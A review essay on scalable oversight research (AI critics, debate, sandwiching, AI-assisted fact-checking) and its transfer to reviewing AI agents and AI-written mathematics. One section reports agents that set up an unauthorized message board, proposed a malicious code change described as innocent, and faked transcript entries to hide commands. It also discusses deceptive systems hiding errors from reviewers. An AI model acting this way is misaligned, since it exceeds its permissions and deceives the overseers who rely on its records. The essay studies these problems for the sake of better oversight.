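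Developers could also ask a one-pass model for chapter summaries, to give raters something short to judge. But unless the model writes the final summary from those chapter summaries alone, a rater could approve them all without checking what the final summary was based on.

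## Giving raters AI critics, debaters and fact-checkers

Researchers can reduce a rater's reading by breaking the summary up and having it judged in stages, or they can leave it whole and let an AI model that has read all the sources help the rater. The model may act as a critic that lists flaws, a debater that argues for one answer against an opponent, or a fact-checker that gives a verdict on each claim with its evidence. The rater still has to decide whether to believe the model. The model's help saves time only if checking a point takes less reading than finding it unaided, and it improves accuracy only if raters can tell good points from bad ones.

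### Critics that look for flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a passage and to write critiques of such summaries. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the kingdom is in a video game.

They tested the critiques on passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each request had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person, and one by the same person with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters listed every flaw they could find, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

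| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which raters reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Across all three kinds of summary, raters with critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. That alone doesn't show that they judged better, because they might have adopted bad critiques. The planted flaws are stronger evidence, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries checked whether raters found the intended flaw and whether the other flaws they reported were valid. The share of valid flaws hardly changed, so raters with critiques also reported more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23 without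 critiques.

Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws, though they had no time limit and the full passage took at most about 12 minutes to read. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task wasn't very hard for people, which left little room for improvement. Critiques might help more when the sources take seven hours to read, but raters would also find it harder to recognize a bad critique.

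Most of the additional flaws were omissions, and many were minor. If a critic identifies an omission and cites the relevant source passage, a rater who hasn't read the sources only has to read that passage and decide whether the missing point matters. But the rater can't conclude that nothing is missing just because the critic finds no omissions.

### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A critic can only help with flaws it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect more than they explained. A model wrote two summaries for the same request, and the researchers picked the better one in two ways:

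- By score: the model estimated the probability that each summary contained a flaw, and they picked the one with the lower probability.
- By critique: the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious the criticism was, and they picked the summary with the less serious flaw.

If people then compare the chosen summary with one picked at random from the same pair, a blind choice wins 50% of the time and a perfect choice wins 75%, counting a tie as half a win. For summaries, the model's scores led to better choices than its critiques did, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Among artificial tasks, the gap appeared for logic puzzles but was reversed for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

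Saunders and colleagues think this suggests that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. They also suggest another explanation, that the score might partly reflect writing style. A model could learn that a certain style tends to go with flawed summaries without finding any particular flaw, and then there would be nothing more to show the rater. An unexplained score can still help researchers decide which claims to sample, but a rater who is told only that a claim looks doubtful has to do the whole search for the flaw.

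### Placing a model between non-experts and experts

To test whether AI help makes people more accurate, researchers need questions that their participants can't answer alone but that somebody else can. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which works like this:

1. Choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than the participants but less reliable than experts.
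2. Have the participants do the task with the model's help and without any help from the experts.
3. Have the experts grade the results at the end.

The participants are like people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do, except that the researchers can find out when the participants were wrong.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic, using published answers instead of the experts. One of their two tasks used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, enough to read about a quarter of a story. They could scroll through the text and chat with a model that had the story in its input.

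| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone, in five minutes | 48.6% |
| The model alone | 59.2% |
| The model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% |
| People with the model, in five minutes | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 86.0% |
| People without the time limit (published estimate) | 93.5% |

Participants did well mainly by using the model to search the story. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for that quotation in the text. When it paraphrased instead, they searched for an unusual term from its reply, such as "radium gun". They found it less helpful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up.

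The result comes from only four people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth who scored 89% without help and so didn't count as a non-expert. Including that person would have raised the unaided average to about 57%. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a summary whose accuracy is unknown. But this feedback probably didn't matter much, because participants improved by less than one percentage point between the first and second halves of their work.

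Answering a multiple-choice question is also easier than checking a summary, because one of the four answers is always right, while a summary may describe an event that isn't in the story.

Courts have a similar problem when they review case files. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes per case to decide whether the file met each legal requirement, with or without an AI assistant. Any requirement they hadn't reached counted as satisfied. An assistant that only helped people finish would therefore change the results without improving their judgments. Researchers who set time limits should count unanswered items separately.

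### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two people or AI models that have read a text argue for different answers, and a rater who has read only part of it, or none, chooses between them. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

The first large tests with long texts were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer. Each argument could have at most 500 characters, plus one to three short excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a rater chose their answer. Raters then had 90 seconds with the story. They were most accurate when they also saw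 the excerpts without the arguments, and least accurate when they had only the story. A quarter of the raters who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The researchers suspected that debate needs the two sides to respond to each other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments, kept only the better half of the raters from a pilot, and gave them five minutes, but the arguments still didn't help. Rewarding raters for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure reduced both right and wrong answers, and the arguments again made no significant difference.

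Later studies were more encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) hid the story from raters and compared debate with consultancy, first with people arguing and then with AI models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates before an AI judge.

| Study | Correct after debate | Correct in the comparison | Comparison |
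|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | 72.2% | 74.8% | Excerpts without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | One human consultant |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 78% | 80% | One AI consultant |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, hard questions | 65.7% | 56.7% | One AI consultant |

(The first row uses the weaker incentive to abstain, and raters abstained about 7% of the time.)

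### Why later debates did better

The results differ partly because the later studies gave debate an easier comparison. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with honest evidence presented without arguments, while the later studies compared it with a consultant who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived raters 40% of the time, which left debate more room to improve on consultancy. Raters might have done as well as after a debate if they had read the best excerpts for both answers without any arguments.

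In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review research on debate and note that it has tended to beat consultancy when the judge can't see the passage, including in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. They also note that the advantage weakens when the passage is visible, and suggest that some of the benefit comes from debaters finding evidence rather than from better checking. This fits the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where the excerpts helped but the arguments didn't. It is also promising for judging summaries of fifty articles, because raters don't have time to find the evidence themselves.

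Most of the benefit of debate seems to come from the judge hearing a case for both answers, and there is now less reason to think that the two sides have to answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, the AI judge's accuracy on hard questions was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with a separate consultant for each answer, and 65.7% with debate. The second consultant therefore gave more than half of the improvement that debate did. On easy questions it gave nearly all of it, with accuracy of 73.5% for one consultant, 82.2% for two and 82.5% for debate. Debates with a single turn also worked as well as debates with two.

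The skill of the raters and debaters also mattered. The best two raters in the study by Michael and colleagues got all 36 of their human debates right. The AI debaters were significantly worse than the human ones at responding to their opponents and providing evidence. They were also worse at defending wrong answers, which may be why a lone AI consultant did so little harm. A consultant that argued better could do more harm, so AI debate and AI consultancy, which tied in 2023, may not tie with today's models.

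Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion and did less checking of its own. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The study had only five pairings and no human raters, so applying its results to summaries is only a reasonable guess.

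Recent studies with people mostly favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, and were more accurate after debates. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence grew about twice as much after consultancy as after debate (20.0% against 9.9%). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions about scientific discoveries before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is no evidence of this because p = 1.0. Comparing judges before and after a debate also can't show whether the arguing helped or whether any relevant information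 would have done the same.

### DeepFact: experts who audit AI verdicts

The questions in these debates had two or four possible answers, whereas a rater checking a deep research report has to search the literature for each claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues tested whether experts would judge such claims better if they audited an AI fact-checker's verdicts.

The experts were PhD students who each wrote six research questions about subjects they had published on. AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and each expert chose the three they felt most confident checking. After the importance- and risk-based sampling described earlier, this left 15 reports and 621 claims to judge.

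The 621 included 143 hidden checks with known answers. The researchers made 120 of them by putting an error into a real sentence. For example, they swapped the findings of two cited studies in one sentence and changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300 in another. The other 23 were true claims with a narrow scope and a citation that clearly supported them. Experts had to pass these checks to receive full pay. When the experts later saw how the researchers had made the checks, they agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so bad checks can't explain the low scores.

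The audit had four steps:

1. Experts judged every claim alone, which produced the first set of labels.
2. An AI fact-checker judged the same claims and gave its reasons and evidence.
3. Where it disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the two cases and accepted the AI's verdict only if its evidence or reasoning was stronger.
4. The accepted changes became the new labels, and a stronger fact-checker challenged them in the next round.

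Experts didn't know how good each fact-checker was, only that both it and they made mistakes.

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the first round, which is little for a gain of 30 points. The whole project still took more than 400 hours, including the time the researchers spent labelling a separate set.

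### What happened when expert and AI disagreed

Huang and colleagues also published how verdicts on the checks changed. Their percentages match the first audit, not all three, and correspond to these numbers of checks:

| Expert alone | Fact-checker | Expert after audit | Share | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
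| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The fact-checker was right about 73% of the time, so after the audit the experts did better than either they or the AI had done alone. It corrected the experts on 22.4% of the checks and misled them on 2.8%. The second figure understates how easily the experts were misled, because the fact-checker could mislead them only where they had started out right. On 23 checks the experts started out right and the fact-checker was wrong, and they changed to the wrong answer on four of these (17%). When the experts were wrong and the fact-checker was right, they accepted the correction 80% of the time.

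With each check treated as a choice between supported and unsupported, the expert and the fact-checker disagreed on 63 checks. The experts would have been right on 23 of these if they had always kept their own answer, and on 40 if they had always deferred to the fact-checker. After the audit they were right on 51, which is the study's best evidence that they weighed the arguments instead of just deferring.

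The audit did nothing for the 16 checks that both got wrong, since there was no dispute to review.

### How much of the gain came from the AI?

The overall accuracy figures are hard to interpret because 120 of the 143 checks were unsupported. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, well above the unaided experts and also above the experts' score after the first audit. Anything that made experts more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores, whether or not they had become better at telling true claims from false ones. Answering "unsupported" every time would be a very poor way to judge a real report, because only 27% of the remaining claims lacked support.

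The final score of 90.9% amounts to 13 mistakes, but it doesn't show which kind. If experts made all 13 by accepting false claims, they caught 89% of the false claims and approved every true one. If they made them all by rejecting true claims, they caught every false claim but rejected more than half of the 23 true ones. Separate accuracy figures for true and false claims would distinguish these cases, and an equal number of each would make the overall score easier to interpret.

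Repeated exposure could also explain some of the gain. The same experts returned to the same claims in every round, and Huang and colleagues say this encouraged careful reconsideration and that experts became more familiar with the material. They don't report a control group that rechecked the claims without AI help. Simply telling an expert that somebody disagrees might prompt them to find their own mistake.

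This study can't separate the effects of a second look, the AI's verdict and the AI's evidence on experts' corrections. Experts corrected none of the 16 mistakes they shared with the fact-checker, but they probably had no reason to look at those claims again, so this result doesn't show whether a second look helps by itself. The evidence probably matters most, since experts chose correctly in 81% of the disputes. A proper test would randomly assign disputed claims to experts who get a second look with no further information, experts who see only the AI's verdict, and experts who also see its evidence.

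### When the AI is wrong

Whether help improves a rater's verdicts depends on how often the AI is right as well as on how critical the rater is:

change in correct verdicts = a × W − b × M

An AI assistant changes the rater's number of correct verdicts by aW − bM. W is the number of claims that the rater gets wrong and the AI gets right, and a is the share of those corrections that the rater accepts. M is the number of claims that the rater gets right and the AI gets wrong, and b is the share of those on which the rater switches to the AI's wrong verdict. In the first *DeepFact* audit, the net gain was 0.80 × 40 − 0.17 × 23, or about 28 more correct verdicts out of 143.

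The same help benefits a good rater much less. Suppose a rater judges 90 of 100 claims correctly alone, the AI judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The AI is then right on 8 of the claims the rater gets wrong (W) and wrong on 18 of the claims the rater gets right (M). With the *DeepFact* rates, the rater gains about three correct verdicts. Dishonest human consultants deceived the raters of Michael and colleagues 40% of the time. If the rater instead gave in to wrong advice that often, the rater would lose about one correct verdict.

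People seem to find it hard to stay critical of an AI that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes helping them do so as a non-trivial problem for scalable oversight. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study accepted confident false claims because they knew too little to question them. Even at maximum confidence, the group's combined vote was wrong on 12% of the story questions and 19% of the specialized exam questions.

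It may help to have raters judge a claim before they see the AI's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. The experts in *DeepFact* always judged a claim first, which may be one reason they resisted most of the wrong advice. Judging first takes longer, because the rater has to do the unaided search as well, but it also gives researchers a record of what the rater would have decided without help.

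Raters' mistakes are more serious when developers train models on the verdicts. A model trained on the approval of hurried raters may learn to produce whatever they fail to question, which can raise approval without raising accuracy. The same risk applies to critics and fact-checkers. A critic trained on how helpful its critiques seem could learn to write persuasive objections to good summaries, and Saunders and colleagues warn that raters may be unable to distinguish these from sound objections to bad ones. Known-answer checks for assisted raters should therefore include some true claims paired with a convincing but wrong critique, so that researchers can measure b directly.

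## What summarization can teach about overseeing AI work

A manager who approves an AI system's code without reading all of it is in much the same position as a rater who approves a summary of fifty articles they haven't read, because both have seen less than the system whose work they are approving. Researchers who study long summaries as a form of scalable oversight hope that what they learn about raters will also apply to managers.

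### The argument

Their argument has five premises:

1. A person has to approve or reject an AI system's work before anyone relies on it.
2. The system has read, written or tried more than this person can examine in the time available.
3. The person therefore decides from part of the evidence, or from somebody else's account of it.
4. People who judge long summaries this way tend to make certain kinds of mistakes.
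5. These mistakes come from seeing so little of the evidence, and not from anything special about summaries.

If all five are true, people who approve other kinds of AI work will make similar mistakes, and methods that help with summaries are worth trying elsewhere.

Premise 1 is a decision about how to use AI, and premise 3 follows from premise 2. The other three are empirical. Premise 2 is easy to confirm by working out reading times. Premise 4 covers four kinds of mistakes, with varying support from the studies of summaries:

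- People approve inaccurate work. In the 2023 audit of search engines, the products with less accurate citations got higher ratings for usefulness.
- Checks of separate parts miss errors in the whole. In OpenAI's 2021 book experiment, a request for a dance looked like a marriage proposal in a single section.
- Missing content is harder to notice than false content. When AI critics helped raters find more flaws in summaries, most of the additional flaws were omissions.
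- A helper can share the mistakes it is supposed to catch. In *DeepFact*, experts corrected none of the mistakes they shared with the fact-checker. There is less evidence on how often a helper shares the mistakes of the system that wrote the text.

Premise 5 is the weakest because researchers have rarely tested it directly. Two cases from 2026 provide some evidence, since the reviewers had far more AI output than they could read and none of it was a summary.

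### Reviewing 70,000 messages in six days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately set up an unauthorized message board. Two reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the reviewers worked.

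They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at an average of one million tokens, reading every transcript once at 240 words a minute would take about 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work.

The reviewers therefore had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and pick out short extracts for them to inspect. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take 28 hours to read at 400 words a page. The reviewers found this analysis hard to understand and said it often failed to highlight the most important findings. They checked what they could, but said they had to rely on the agents "to a substantial extent".

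Some of the helpers' errors went unnoticed for a while. One helper left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors nobody has caught.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that as a helper it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to private code and described it as innocent. The helper's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers had a second helper, running the same model, look at the case, but it didn't correct the bias and suggested that the first account may have been too harsh. METR saw no evidence that either helper was deliberately misleading the reviewers, but couldn't rule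 it out.

*How good are slop vestigators* describes a test of how well AI agents do this kind of work. Researchers gave the agents logs from another message board, on a German wiki, that people had already investigated, and scored how many of the human findings the agents reproduced. The best models covered up to 51%. A correct finding that the human investigators had missed would presumably earn no credit, as with any fixed list. OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to suggest that the agents under investigation came from a company's internal deployment. This was true even after the researchers altered the data to make those agents look like Anthropic's, which simple loyalty to OpenAI wouldn't explain. The difference between models is a good reason to use helpers from more than one developer.

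METR's reviewers also used some of the methods that researchers use to evaluate summaries. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They also reconstructed the times of the agents' actions and, as a known-answer check, tested the reconstruction method on 20 actions for which OpenAI could supply the exact time.

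Such checks show how reliable particular steps were, but they can't give an error rate for the conclusions, because that would require someone to establish what happened in a large sample of very long transcripts. When the sources are fifty articles, researchers can pay someone to read them all later and find out how often the raters were wrong.

The records were also less trustworthy than a set of news articles. A rater who checks a summary of fifty articles can usually assume that the summarizer hasn't edited them, but over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked to show a different command from the one they had run. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique.

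### 722 manuscripts, some with machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results also have a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not.

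Summaries have no equivalent of Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. Someone who trusts Lean only has to check that the formal theorem matches what the manuscript claims, and doesn't have to follow the proof. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems on unsolved problems, is more cautious. Its *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* says it decided against requiring Lean proofs partly because Lean may have obscure bugs that an AI system could exploit. Epoch AI counts a solution in its main results only after a mathematician confirms it.

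Somebody has to read the argument in any manuscript without a formal proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. A reviewer who read only one of those two and took the construction as given could have approved every line. Raters in OpenAI's book experiment were in a similar position when they had to treat the model's earlier summaries as correct.

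None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). He argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found a lot more by now. That is some evidence, but he was writing soon after the release, and its strength depends on how many manuscripts anyone had read closely. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, of which he considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified. It also quotes a mathematician who found even the list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages, overwhelming.

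Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

A random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate than waiting for complaints, but it would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If experts refereed a random 30 of the 216 main results without formal proofs and found nothing wrong, there could still be 19 wrong proofs among the 216, because a sample of that size would miss all 19 about 5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that experts recognize a wrong proof when they read one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten earlier attempts at research-level problems, including one that the company initially believed was probably correct and later concluded was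 wrong.

Formal proofs also have limits as a check on written work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a formal proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. But mathematicians who relied on it to verify the paper were relying on a check of a different argument.

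Lean can't detect missing content such as an omitted citation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, all with formal proofs. The company said that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts spent days reading the nearly 250-page paper. Scientific American reported that they found two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. They could notice this because they already knew the literature.

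The October release also leaves out the thousands of problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve, which Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish. Without the failed attempts, outsiders can't tell how often the model writes a convincing proof that turns out to be wrong.

### Work with no source to consult

For a summary, the source collection settles whether each claim has support. Other kinds of work need different checks:

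| Kind of work | What could settle whether it is right | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Reading the source collection | Whether the sources are right |
| Mathematical proof | A formal proof | Whether the result is new, important and the one described in the text |
| Code | Running tests | What happens in cases nobody tested |
| Experiment | Repeating it | Whether it was the right experiment to do |
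| Long plan | Carrying it out | Whether another plan would have worked better |

Tests can reveal a fault in seconds without anyone reading the code, which is a big advantage over any method available for checking summaries. But they have the same weaknesses as a fixed list of questions. For example, a developer who has the tests can write a program just to pass them.

A long plan is at the other extreme. Suppose an AI system proposes a five-year program to reduce infections in a hospital. The manager can check the price of the air filters and whether the plan's account of the cited trials is accurate, but can't look up whether infections will fall. Even if they do fall, they might have fallen without the program.

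Scores based on separate claims are also less informative for some AI work. A summary with one false claim out of 40 may still be useful, but a proof with one false step may prove nothing. Two pieces of code that each work correctly can fail together if one measures distance in miles and the other expects kilometers. Reviewers can still check the parts separately, but averaging their verdicts would hide the failure.

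### The case against transfer

There is a strong case that results from reading tasks won't transfer to overseeing more advanced AI systems. A rater who judges a long summary usually has the ability but not the time, and could find most of the answers given seven hours with the fifty articles. People who oversee more advanced systems may lack the ability too. Most of them couldn't judge a proof in number theory, for example, even with an extra week.

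AI assistants and debaters seem to help raters on reading tasks partly by finding relevant passages, which may be of little use when no passage contains the answer. Most of the summarizers in these studies also made their mistakes by accident, whereas a deceptive system could deliberately put its errors where people are unlikely to look.

This is a good reason not to assume that a method will work elsewhere because it worked on summaries, but it is less convincing as an objection to premise 5. METR's reviewers and the mathematicians were experts and still had far too much to read. They faced errors that spread from one document to others, missing content that was hard to notice, and helpers that interpreted events from the wrong point of view. More expertise helps with some of these problems but doesn't give reviewers more time to read. Much of oversight is also reading, even when the subject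 is an agent's behavior.

The objection about deliberate deception is partly testable with summaries. Saunders and colleagues had people plant subtle flaws in summaries, and raters missed more than half of the flaws even with an AI critic's help. That doesn't show what a capable AI system could hide, but such a system would probably hide its errors at least as well as these people did.

A method's failure on summaries is probably better evidence about how it will do on other work than its success, which justifies only a trial there. If a method can't help raters judge summaries, where the answer exists and they could in principle look it up, there is little reason to expect it to help them judge a five-year plan. Methods that depend on running something, such as tests, are an exception, because a summary can't be run.

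OpenAI's manuscripts would be good material for such a trial. The company revised another 14 when it withdrew the three, and it keeps earlier versions public, so researchers have real errors whose location is known. The researchers could add manuscripts with formal proofs that match the text, and alter a sign or an assumption in copies of some. Mathematicians who hadn't heard about the corrections would then judge the manuscripts with or without an AI critic. If the mathematicians mostly caught errors visible on a single page and missed those inherited from another manuscript, that would support premise 5. If they caught both kinds equally often, the comparison with summaries would look much weaker.
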